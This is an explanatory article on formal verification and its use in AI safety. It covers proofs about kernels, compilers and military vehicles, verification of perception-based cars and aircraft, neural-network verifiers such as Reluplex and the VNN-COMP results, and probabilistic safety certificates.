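# Formal Verification Researchers in AI Safety and the Guaranteed-Safe AI Programme

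## What formal verification proves, and what it had achieved before machine learning

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses machine-checkable mathematics to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It is one of the formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques for describing, building and checking systems. Its practitioners have mostly worked on systems that people design in full detail, such as processors, compilers and flight-control software. From 2016 on, some of them turned to AI safety. In 2024 several joined AI safety researchers in proposing "guaranteed-safe AI", a family of approaches that seek quantitative guarantees about what an AI system will do, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the largest programme built on these ideas.

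AI systems learn their behaviour through training rather than from instructions that someone wrote. AI safety researchers worry that these systems may pursue aims their developers never intended, or that people may misuse them to do great harm. This worry grows as the systems become more capable, because a test shows only how a system behaved in the situations testers thought to try.

Can formal verification, which proves things about fully described systems, help make AI safe, and what happened when its researchers tried? Much of the answer depends on what a proof about a machine establishes, and on what such proofs had achieved and how much effort they took before the field turned to machine learning.

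### A proof about a heater

A simple heater controller might read the room temperature once a minute, in whole degrees. If the reading is 19 or below, it runs the heater for the next minute. Otherwise, it leaves the heater off.

To prove anything about this arrangement, we first need a model of how the room responds. Suppose the temperature rises by one or two degrees a minute with the heater on, and falls by one or two with it off. The model doesn't specify which of the two amounts occurs or how likely each is. Specialists call this nondeterminism, and it means the proof must cover every option. We then need a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what counts as acceptable. Here, the specification is that a room that starts between 18 and 21 degrees stays in that range for ever.

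The proof then has eight cases. From 18 the room goes to 19 or 20, and from 19 to 20 or 21. From 20 it goes to 19 or 18, and from 21 to 20 or 19. All eight results are in range, so the room is still in range after one minute, and by the same reasoning after every later minute. These eight checks cover infinitely many possible histories, which no amount of testing could do. A condition that every step preserves is called an invariant, and finding invariants takes most of the work in real proofs.

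If someone opens a window in January, the room drops three degrees with the heater off, from 20 to 17. The specification fails even though the proof contains no mistake, because the proof assumed that the room loses at most two degrees a minute. A more cautious modeller would have used an over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour the real room can show and possibly more. This controller would then have failed the proof, and its designer would have had to find a better controller.

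The specification can also be too weak. Ours allows the controller to switch the heater on and off every minute (19, 20, 19, 20), which would probably ruin the heater. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a survey of what formal methods had achieved by then, warns in italics that the results apply only if the assumptions hold and that the guarantees may be weaker than needed.

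### What the machine does, and what it can't do

Real systems have too many cases to work through by hand. A model checker automatically explores every reachable state of a model. This works well until there are too many states, and thirty independent on–off switches already have about a billion settings. Automated solvers instead turn a question about a program into a huge logical formula and search for values that make it true. SAT solvers handle formulas built from true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers add other types of data, such as integers and arrays. These tools improved quickly. Fisher and colleagues describe an experiment that ran a decade of prize-winning SAT solvers on the same 2011 computer. The best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds.

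A proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Coq, requires more work from the user, who writes the proof with some automated help. A small trusted program checks every step. The advantage, as Heiser (2021) points out in *Verification and seL4*, is that theorem proving can handle very large and even infinite state spaces.

Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, and formal verification takes advantage of this. A proof certificate is an object that establishes a property and is easy to check. The same approach works for results other than proofs, because a complicated, untrusted program can produce a result if a simple, trusted one checks it. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Xavier Leroy describes how his compiler assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers. The sophisticated algorithm for this was hard to prove correct, so he instead wrote a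 simple checker for its output and proved the checker correct. If the check fails, compilation stops.

Verification researchers insist on soundness, which means that whatever a method declares true is true. They are much less strict about completeness, the ability to establish every truth of the relevant kind. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified, because it never produces wrong code, but is useless. A soundness proof therefore doesn't show whether a tool works well in practice, so people use ordinary testing to find out.

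This also explains why a famous impossibility result does less damage than one might expect. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But the theorem rules out only a tool that always answers, and always correctly. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, keep the demand that every answer be correct and let the tool reply "unknown". Engineers can also choose to write programs whose proofs go through. The designers of the seL4 operating-system kernel, described below, banned awkward features of the C language and arranged the rest to suit the proof, and they did prove that every call to the kernel terminates. (Whether similar theorems limit what anyone can prove about AI, where nobody picks the program line by line, is a separate argument.)

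### Two verified programs

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so that a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believed to be the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel always does what its specification requires. The kernel came to 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof to 200,000 lines of Isabelle.

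The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each operation does but leaves many choices open. For instance, its scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. A more detailed version fills in the data structures and sets a particular scheduling rule. The third level is the C code. The team proved refinement between each level and the next, which means that every behaviour of the lower level is also a behaviour of the upper one. The C code therefore cannot do anything the abstract specification rules out.

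The team modelled the programs running on top of the kernel as fully nondeterministic, meaning that a program may change anything it has access to in any way. The proof therefore covers buggy and malicious programs along with well-behaved ones, and the verifiers did not have to understand any of them.

Verification found 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that student projects and an early port to other hardware had already uncovered. Many were typing errors, and quite a few of those could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

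The guarantee has limits, which the team has documented with unusual care. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, because the proof excludes the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the system. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. Later work removed that assumption for some processors, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists correct hardware as an assumption. It also states that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, which leak secrets through how long an operation takes. Klein and colleagues themselves raise the cynic's objection that the proof might show only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They grant this, but reply that the specification is a third of the length of the code, is easier to reason about, and rules out whole classes of error.

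Leroy's CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into instructions for a processor. Its theorem is short. If the compiler turns a source program $S$ into machine code $C$, and $S$ runs with observable behaviour $B$, where $B$ is anything other than a crash or similar error, then $C$ runs with behaviour $B$ too:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(S)=\mathrm{OK}(C)\ \wedge\ S\Downarrow B\ \Rightarrow\ C\Downarrow B$$

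The whole development took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years, and the correctness proof made up 76% of those lines.

The programming-language researcher John Regehr later tested CompCert independently, using a tool his group built to run compilers on random programs. In 2011 he reported 325 bugs across various C compilers, including some in CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, the CompCert bugs were in a front end that Leroy had not yet verified and in the model of the hardware, both of which the proof had assumed to be correct. Regehr's group found no wrong translations in the verified middle of the compiler after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler they tested had bugs there. This is strong evidence that the proof held for the part of the compiler it covered.

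### Systems with a physical world attached

A kernel's specification mentions only things like memory addresses and running programs, so its verifiers don't have to model anything outside the computer. Researchers on cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on physical processes (a car, an aircraft, a power grid), have always had to model those processes too. To prove that a car does not hit a wall, for example, they need an equation for how the car moves.

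A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes with constant deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $b$ at 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 25 metres. On a wet road $b$ might be 5, which increases the distance to 40 metres, so a controller proved safe for $b = 8$ that starts braking 25 metres from a wall will hit it. Researchers in this field routinely asked which values of $b$ to allow, and what the car should do when road conditions put $b$ outside them, well before any of them took up AI.

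The most ambitious test of verified software on vehicles was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter, a Boeing helicopter called the Unmanned Little Bird and some ground vehicles, and a "red team" of professional attackers tried to break in. The attackers had six weeks at a time, the complete source code and all the design documents, but DARPA ruled out physical access to the vehicle and assumed that the hardware was sound.

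At the start, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Sixteen months later they attacked a version with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. Its builders had proved that the code never misuses memory, drops any malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acts on every proper message. They had not proved that the aircraft flew correctly in every respect, but according to Fisher and colleagues, the red team could not get in.

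In the next, harder round, the developers used seL4 to split the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code, while the other ran unverified Linux with a camera application, on the realistic assumption that developers can never replace all the software on a vehicle. DARPA gave the attackers full administrator rights to the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application but got no further, and the flight-critical functions kept running. DARPA's *HACMS* recounts a later test in which they attacked the helicopter from inside such a partition while two test pilots were flying it, and failed again.

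DARPA adds that nobody has successfully hacked the system since. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but states that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. On one aircraft the red team got round the geofence, the software that should keep a vehicle inside a set area. This need not contradict DARPA's account, since Draper does not name the aircraft. The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had used a poor model of how fast it could slow down. Draper classes both failures as weaknesses of specification. The second is a real case of the wet-road problem, in which the value of $b$ is wrong.

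### The price

The usual figure for seL4 is 27 person-years of work for about 9,300 lines of code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein's team breaks this down. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. A proof for one important speed-up added 0.4, and the security proofs added 4.1. The team thought a second kernel of the same kind would need only 8 person-years.

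Proofs also need upkeep, because a change to the code can break them. A new system call that interacted little with the rest of seL4 took less than a week to re-verify. Another change touched under 5% of the code but affected many of the invariants, and re-verifying it took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people should write a program and its proof together rather than try to verify existing software, because the programmer can then choose whatever makes the proof easier.

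Few people could do this work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Large companies that wanted some of the benefit mostly used cheaper, more limited methods. Facebook's Infer, for example, checks a change to the company's phone apps in under ten minutes, but it establishes only the absence of two kinds of bug. In 2026 Nora Ammann, who directs the ARIA programme, wrote in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument", though by then AI systems that write proofs had begun to reduce the cost.

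## The first research programme for verified AI (2016–2022)

Early in 2016, the AI safety agenda *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) pointed to seL4 and HACMS as signs that people could one day verify AI too. Russell and his colleagues hoped that developers would verify the designs of AI systems as well as the software underneath. A few months later, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) explained why this would be hard. Its three authors worked on verification and control, and wrote it in response to a call for papers from a workshop on the safety and control of AI. They defined "verified AI" as the goal of building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically specified requirements.

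A verifier in their account takes three inputs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment and a property $\Phi$. It checks whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$, and if not, it usually returns a counterexample. In the heater example, $S$ is the controller, $E$ is the room and $\Phi$ is the permitted temperature range. The 2024 framework for guaranteed-safe AI has much the same parts. The three researchers listed five challenges, most of which arise because nobody knows how to write these inputs for a system such as a self-driving car. The first version of the list counted training data and scale separately, and a 2017 revision merged them and added the goal of building systems correct from the start.

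### Writing down the environment

A device driver exchanges a known set of signals with the rest of the computer, so a verifier can allow almost any behaviour through those signals and still prove something useful about the driver. A car in rush-hour traffic has no such known set of inputs, and Seshia and colleagues wrote that it "may be impossible even to precisely define all the variables" that a model of its surroundings would need, let alone every way they might change.

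Over-approximation, the usual remedy, doesn't help much here. If the model allows every other driver to swerve at any moment, it contains a crash for every possible controller, including one that stays parked. The verifier then reports many failures that would never happen on a real road. Verification researchers had put the problem of open environments first on their own list in 2016, eight years before outside critics began raising it as an objection to guaranteed-safe AI.

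Their proposed answer was "introspective" modelling. Designers look for assumptions $A$ about the surroundings that are enough for the car to meet $\Phi$, without trying to describe everything around it, and the car checks $A$ as it drives. Ideally $A$ is the weakest sufficient assumption. By the stopping-distance formula, a car at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 50 metres ahead can stop in time if its deceleration $b$ is at least 4 metres per second squared. This is the weakest assumption, but the car can't measure $b$ until it brakes. A designer might settle for "the road is dry", which is easier to check but rules out many wet roads on which the car would have stopped. Seshia and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off, and report that in simple cases they had extracted assumptions a car could monitor.

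I think the weak point is fairly clear, though.

A monitor can only check sensor readings against stated assumptions, so it helps on a wet road only if a designer included an assumption about tyre grip.

For the parts of the environment that designers can describe, Daniel Fremont and colleagues at Berkeley developed Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a whole family of scenes. Two lines adapted from Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, show how it works:

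```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. The second puts another car 20 to 40 metres ahead of it and up to 10 metres to either side, with every position equally likely. Anything the programmer leaves out takes a sensible default, so both cars face along the road and the first one sits at a random point on it. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over scenes. Programmers can add constraints and behaviour over time. They can also narrow a scenario from "a car on the road" to one exact position, or start from a known failure and let its details vary. About twenty lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, whereas a dozen cars placed purely at random would face sideways or overlap.

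In principle, one could combine a Scenic program with the car's software and prove properties of the combined system, but Scenic's designers mostly used it to generate scenes for training and testing. The language is still in use. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), for example, compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic scenarios.

### Specifying the car instead of the camera

Nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. This would be just as true if a programmer had written the recognition software by hand. Seshia and colleagues suggested changing the problem and specifying the behaviour of the whole car. "The car never comes within 2.5 metres of a pedestrian" needs only positions, and in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, it is a single line:

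$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{dist} > 2.5)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment". A requirement on the whole car also shows which of the camera's mistakes matter. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) simulated a car with automatic emergency braking as it approached a stationary vehicle. Radar measured the distance up to 30 metres, and beyond that the car relied on a camera and an image-recognition network.

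They first ran the simulation with an imaginary network that was always right, and then with one that was always wrong. By comparing the two, they found a region of starting speeds and distances in which the car was safe only if the network detected the obstacle. They then searched that region for images that a real network got wrong. At 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, a missed detection by the network AlexNet led to a crash. At 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, the car avoided the obstacle despite the error. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, which made no difference because radar covers that range.

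This was a search for failures, which specialists call falsification. Dreossi and colleagues state that one cannot expect to prove such systems correct.

### Modelling the network and searching for failures

Someone verifying a C program has the program's text and mainly needs to strip out irrelevant detail. A neural network has thousands or millions of numerical parameters with no obvious meaning, and a colour input image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values. Some systems also keep learning in use, so a proof about a network may not cover it after it changes. Seshia and colleagues proposed replacing the network with a simpler description that a verifier can handle, and building systems that explain their predictions.

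The braking study included a version of this. Dreossi and colleagues described each picture by three numbers (the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness) and fitted a simple function that predicts when the network will miss the car. On 300 test pictures, the function disagreed with AlexNet about 9% of the time and with Inception-v3 about 17%. That is good enough to suggest where to look for failures. It can't support a proof, because the real network makes mistakes that the simple function leaves out. (Other groups were building tools that prove facts about a network directly.)

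The fourth challenge was computing power and the algorithms to use it. A car combines continuous motion with sudden switches between modes, and even for fairly simple systems of this kind no algorithm can always decide whether a given state is reachable. Seshia and colleagues called for randomised and quantitative methods, which measure how nearly a system fails as well as whether it does. For the pedestrian requirement, the margin is

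$$\rho = \min_t \mathit{dist}(t) - 2.5$$

A positive $\rho$ means the drive was safe, and a search program can look for drives with smaller and smaller $\rho$ until it finds one with a negative value.

The group also tried this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that used a camera to steer a plane along a runway. Boeing wanted the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. For *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues wrote a Scenic program that varied the starting position, clouds, rain and time of day. They ran over 4,000 simulations in which the plane had ten seconds to reach the centreline and then had to stay near it. The plane did so in 55% of the runs and left the runway in 9%.

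TaxiNet performed poorly in the early morning and at runway intersections. More surprisingly, it also performed poorly on clear afternoons, when the light was good. The team noticed that the plane's own shadow came into view shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Nobody had listed the shadow as a variable. The team could find it only because the simulator drew shadows, and a simulator without them would have overstated TaxiNet's performance.

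Retraining on scenes from Scenic raised the success rate to 86% and cut runway departures to 0.5%. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though TaxiNet was only a prototype. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design as well as testing, and a trained network offers little of that understanding.

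All these results came from simulators. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) added tests with a real car on a track in California. The team first built a detailed digital copy of the track and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. About 2% of 1,294 simulations broke the 2.5-metre requirement. The team then picked seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, using a dummy as the pedestrian. Five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the fifteen runs predicted to be safe were safe.

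So the simulator was a good guide to which tests were worth running, at least in this small sample, but a poor basis for a proof. In one case the simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while the real one came within 1.94 metres, measured from the car's centre. A proof about the simulated car would carry over to the real car if the team could bound how far the real path strays from the simulated one. In the four runs they could compare, the gap was between 5 and 11 on a scale that treats one metre and one second as equal. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not yet accurate enough for guarantees.

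### Contracts between components

The fifth challenge was to build systems that are correct from the start. For a large system, engineers use contracts to split the proof into parts. A component's contract pairs an assumption about its inputs with a guarantee about its outputs when that assumption holds. If each component satisfies its contract, and its guarantee implies the next component's assumption, engineers can prove properties of the whole system without analysing all the components at once.

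The car in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the brakes take hold half a second after the camera reports an obstacle, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow. The braking controller can therefore guarantee that the car won't hit a stationary obstacle, assuming the camera reports every such obstacle at least 35 metres ahead. This assumption becomes the guarantee that the camera must provide, perhaps with an assumption of its own, such as daylight.

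Dividing the proof between components requires a contract for each one. An engineer can prove the controller's contract, but the camera's is hard to specify because "obstacle" has no definition in pixels, a problem that system-level specification had avoided. By 2022 the three researchers acknowledged that a complete contract for perception might be impossible. They suggested deriving partial contracts from an analysis of the whole car, as in the braking study.

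They also wanted to feed counterexamples back into training, which the TaxiNet team did once by hand, and to combine proofs at design time with checks during operation. In an older design called Simplex, a complex unverified controller drives until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple verified controller takes over. This suits a car fairly well, since slowing down is usually safe. But if the monitor relies on the same camera, and the camera misses the pedestrian, the monitor gets no signal to switch controllers.

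### Probability and data

In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), Jeannette Wing, a formal methods researcher at Columbia University, named probability and data as the two main differences between classical verification and the verification of learned models. She writes the classical task as $E, M \models P$, which means that system $M$ has property $P$ in environment $E$. For ordinary software, $P$ is typically a yes-or-no statement about every input or every run, such as "the program never deadlocks". For a learned model, the desired property is often statistical, such as a recruiting tool treating two groups of applicants alike on average. The proof must then handle probabilities and real numbers.

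She overstates the case by describing the numbers on a network's connections as probabilities. They are ordinary weights, and many networks always give the same answer to the same input. Her argument still holds, because the inputs come from an uncertain world.

In her view, data is perhaps the more significant difference. She proposes to write the task as $D, M \models P$, where $D$ covers both the data developers have and the data the model will later be used on. It is then unclear what "for all" should mean in a proof. The model only has to work for input distributions that occur in the real world, rather than every imaginable one, so someone has to specify which those are. The natural assumptions to make about unseen data are the ones used to build the model, so an error in them would undermine both the model and the proof.

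Wing recognises this circularity and suggests checking $D$ separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it. Either would catch some errors. But statistical tests need data, which is scarcest for the rare events that cause accidents, so the environment problem recurs here. She also accepts that "verification of AI systems will be limited to what can be formalized", and doubts that every property people care about, such as transparency or ethics, can be.

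### What "safety" meant

Safety had a narrow meaning in this work. Wing explained it as whether the system does no harm, and in logic a safety property states that some bad event never happens. For the Berkeley group, the bad event was a collision or a plane leaving the runway, caused by a component that made mistakes. In a 2021 talk, Seshia said he was concerned because neural networks are easy to fool and because perception might have failed in accidents, some of them fatal, involving self-driving cars. Wing described the AI systems of the day as built for particular tasks, such as recognising faces or playing Go.

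Seshia and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, as a complementary perspective. But their own programme did not address a highly capable general system that might pursue its own aims, deceive the people testing it or help someone build a weapon. Their best specifications worked because a car acts on the world through its steering, accelerator and brakes, and a single distance captures much of the harm it can do. Nobody had an equivalent measure for a system that writes software or answers questions about chemistry.

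## Proofs about systems that contain neural networks

While the Berkeley group searched for failures in simulation, other verification researchers worked on proofs. Some tried to prove which outputs a network could give over a whole range of inputs. Others mostly ignored the network's internals and tried to prove that the machine it controls stays safe. Both approaches produced proofs, but for systems that are tiny compared with a modern language model.

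### Reluplex

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice on inputs that were not tested.

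Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved facts about these networks over whole regions of encounters. The networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

$$\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

If we knew for every ReLU whether its input was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a linear formula. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, could then determine whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. But each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, possible combinations of signs. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm solves every case quickly.

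Reluplex delays these choices as long as it can. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Along the way, it narrows the range of each variable. If this shows that a ReLU's input can't be negative, Reluplex no longer has to consider the negative case. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

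Under one property, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed limit (low scores are best) when an intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead.

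A related property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst of the five scores when the intruder is far away and slow. The fault was in the specification. Katz and colleagues explain that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn.

### Bounds that come out too wide

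Most newer tools start with bound propagation, which takes less computation. They pass ranges through the network one layer at a time to compute a range that certainly contains every possible output. If this over-approximation contains no forbidden output, that proves the network never produces one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the forbidden outputs in the range.

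The ranges can be far too wide even for a trivial network. Take

$$y=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x),\qquad x\in[0,1]$$

The output is always 0. But a tool that tracks only intervals bounds each ReLU's output between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest possible value from the smallest, and the smallest from the largest, then gives $[-1,1]$ as the range for $y$. This range is too wide because the tool doesn't track that both terms come from the same $x$. In a deep network, this imprecision builds up from layer to layer.

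Linear bound propagation keeps some of that information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in $x$. On $[0,1]$ the ReLU simply equals $x$, so the tool computes $x-x=0$ and gets the exact answer. It is harder if $x$ can lie anywhere in $[-1,1]$, because the ReLU then has a bend in it. The best line above it is $(x+1)/2$. Below it, any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. With $\alpha=0$ the tool again finds only that $y$ is in $[-1,1]$, but with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ it gets

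$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{x}{2}=\frac12$$

and, by symmetry, $y\ge-\tfrac12$. To do better, it can split the problem at $x=0$. The ReLU is a straight line on each side, so both halves give exactly 0.

The strongest tools combine these steps. They choose the slopes $\alpha$ with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks, split cases only where the bounds are still too wide, and run thousands of these calculations at once on graphics processors.

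### What the tools can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

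The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy benchmark. Three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, and one of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. The table gives the winner's results on these and four other sets of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property to prove | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a region of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
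| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence vectors gets the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label stays correct if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label stays correct under small changes to the image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label stays correct under small changes to the image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

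The tool did better on the largest network than on transformers less than a thousandth of its size, because the number of parameters matters less than how many parts of the network could be either on or off, depending on the input. Some of the VGG16 cases change only a single pixel, which leaves most ReLUs fixed on or off. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also multiply numbers that both depend on the input, and these products are hard to bound. For example, if $x$ is in $[-1,1]$, interval arithmetic gives the range of $x\cdot x$ as $[-1,1]$, although $x\cdot x$ can't be negative.

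Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases. I would not rely on that result. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reports a proof would rarely be caught there, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and the winner gave one. These verifiers are large programs that nobody has verified. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof certificate with each positive answer. Vibecheck, which came second and gave no wrong answers, is largely the work of an AI system, the coding tool Claude Code, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used to build it in two months.

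The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to people who work on chatbots. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers drew a box around the numbers for a question and its paraphrases, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner found a counterexample in 61% of cases. Its proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

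### The distance to a frontier model

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers in the table. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". He considers a model with a few billion parameters very small, but still far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

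The 2026 results support him on size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also supports him. It tried to certify that GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next-word prediction when its input changes very slightly. The method multiplies its estimate of the possible change by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 let some false claims through. A factor of 2 let none through in 150 tests, but it cut the share of cases certified at one level of change from 54% to 40%. Such tests provide useful evidence, but not a proof.

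Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verification tools often treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, while computers round them. He calls conclusions reached this way "completely irrelevant". Rounding is a real problem. Katz and colleagues admitted that they could not guarantee their own tool's soundness because of it, and Ladner and colleagues say that some borderline counterexamples still depend on how a computer rounds. But "completely irrelevant" is an overstatement, because a proof still holds after rounding if its margin is larger than a known bound on the rounding error. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

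Stating the properties to be proved seems to me a bigger obstacle than size or rounding. Nearly all the image proofs show that the label stays the same for one picture and its close neighbours, which is easy to write down because someone has already labelled the picture. A tool that could handle a trillion parameters would still need a mathematical statement of what a language model must not do.

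Even for images, guarantees of this kind are hard to obtain. One of the benchmark's networks, trained to be easy to verify, labels 57% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If each colour value may change by up to 8/255, α,β-CROWN can certify the correct label for only 35% of the pictures.

### A certificate for a tank

Suppose a neural network operates the valve of a water tank. The water level starts at 2, and each minute it falls by 1 with probability 0.6 or rises by 1 with probability 0.4. The tank shuts down safely at level 0 and overflows at level 10. We want to bound the chance that it ever overflows. We don't need the network's weights for this, because the two probabilities already account for the network's behaviour.

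Give each level $x$ a score $V(x)=1.5^x$. The average score after one more minute is

$$0.6\cdot1.5^{x-1}+0.4\cdot1.5^{x+1}=1.5^x(0.4+0.6)=1.5^x$$

So the score stays the same on average. Imagine a very large number of these tanks, all starting at level 2, and let each one keep its final score after it stops. Their average score starts at $1.5^2=2.25$ and remains there for ever. A tank that has overflowed has a score of $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7, and no tank has a negative score. If more than 3.9% of the tanks overflowed, those tanks alone would push the average above 2.25. Therefore

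$$P(\text{overflow})\le\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^{10}}\approx0.039$$

The exact chance is about 0.022. The bound is higher because it leaves out the scores of the tanks that shut down safely, which are 1 rather than 0. Including those scores gives $57.7p+(1-p)=2.25$, where $p$ is the chance of overflow, and solving for $p$ gives the exact chance.

The bound covers all future time, but it depends on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 being right.

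$V$ is a proof certificate, and checking it takes one line of algebra. A score whose average never rises is called a supermartingale. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version that also proves a system reaches its target. The score must never be negative, and it must be at most 1 at the start and at least some number $\lambda>1$ wherever the system is unsafe. It must also fall by at least a fixed amount on average at each step until the system reaches the target or the score exceeds $\lambda$. By the same argument as for the tank, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $1/\lambda$.

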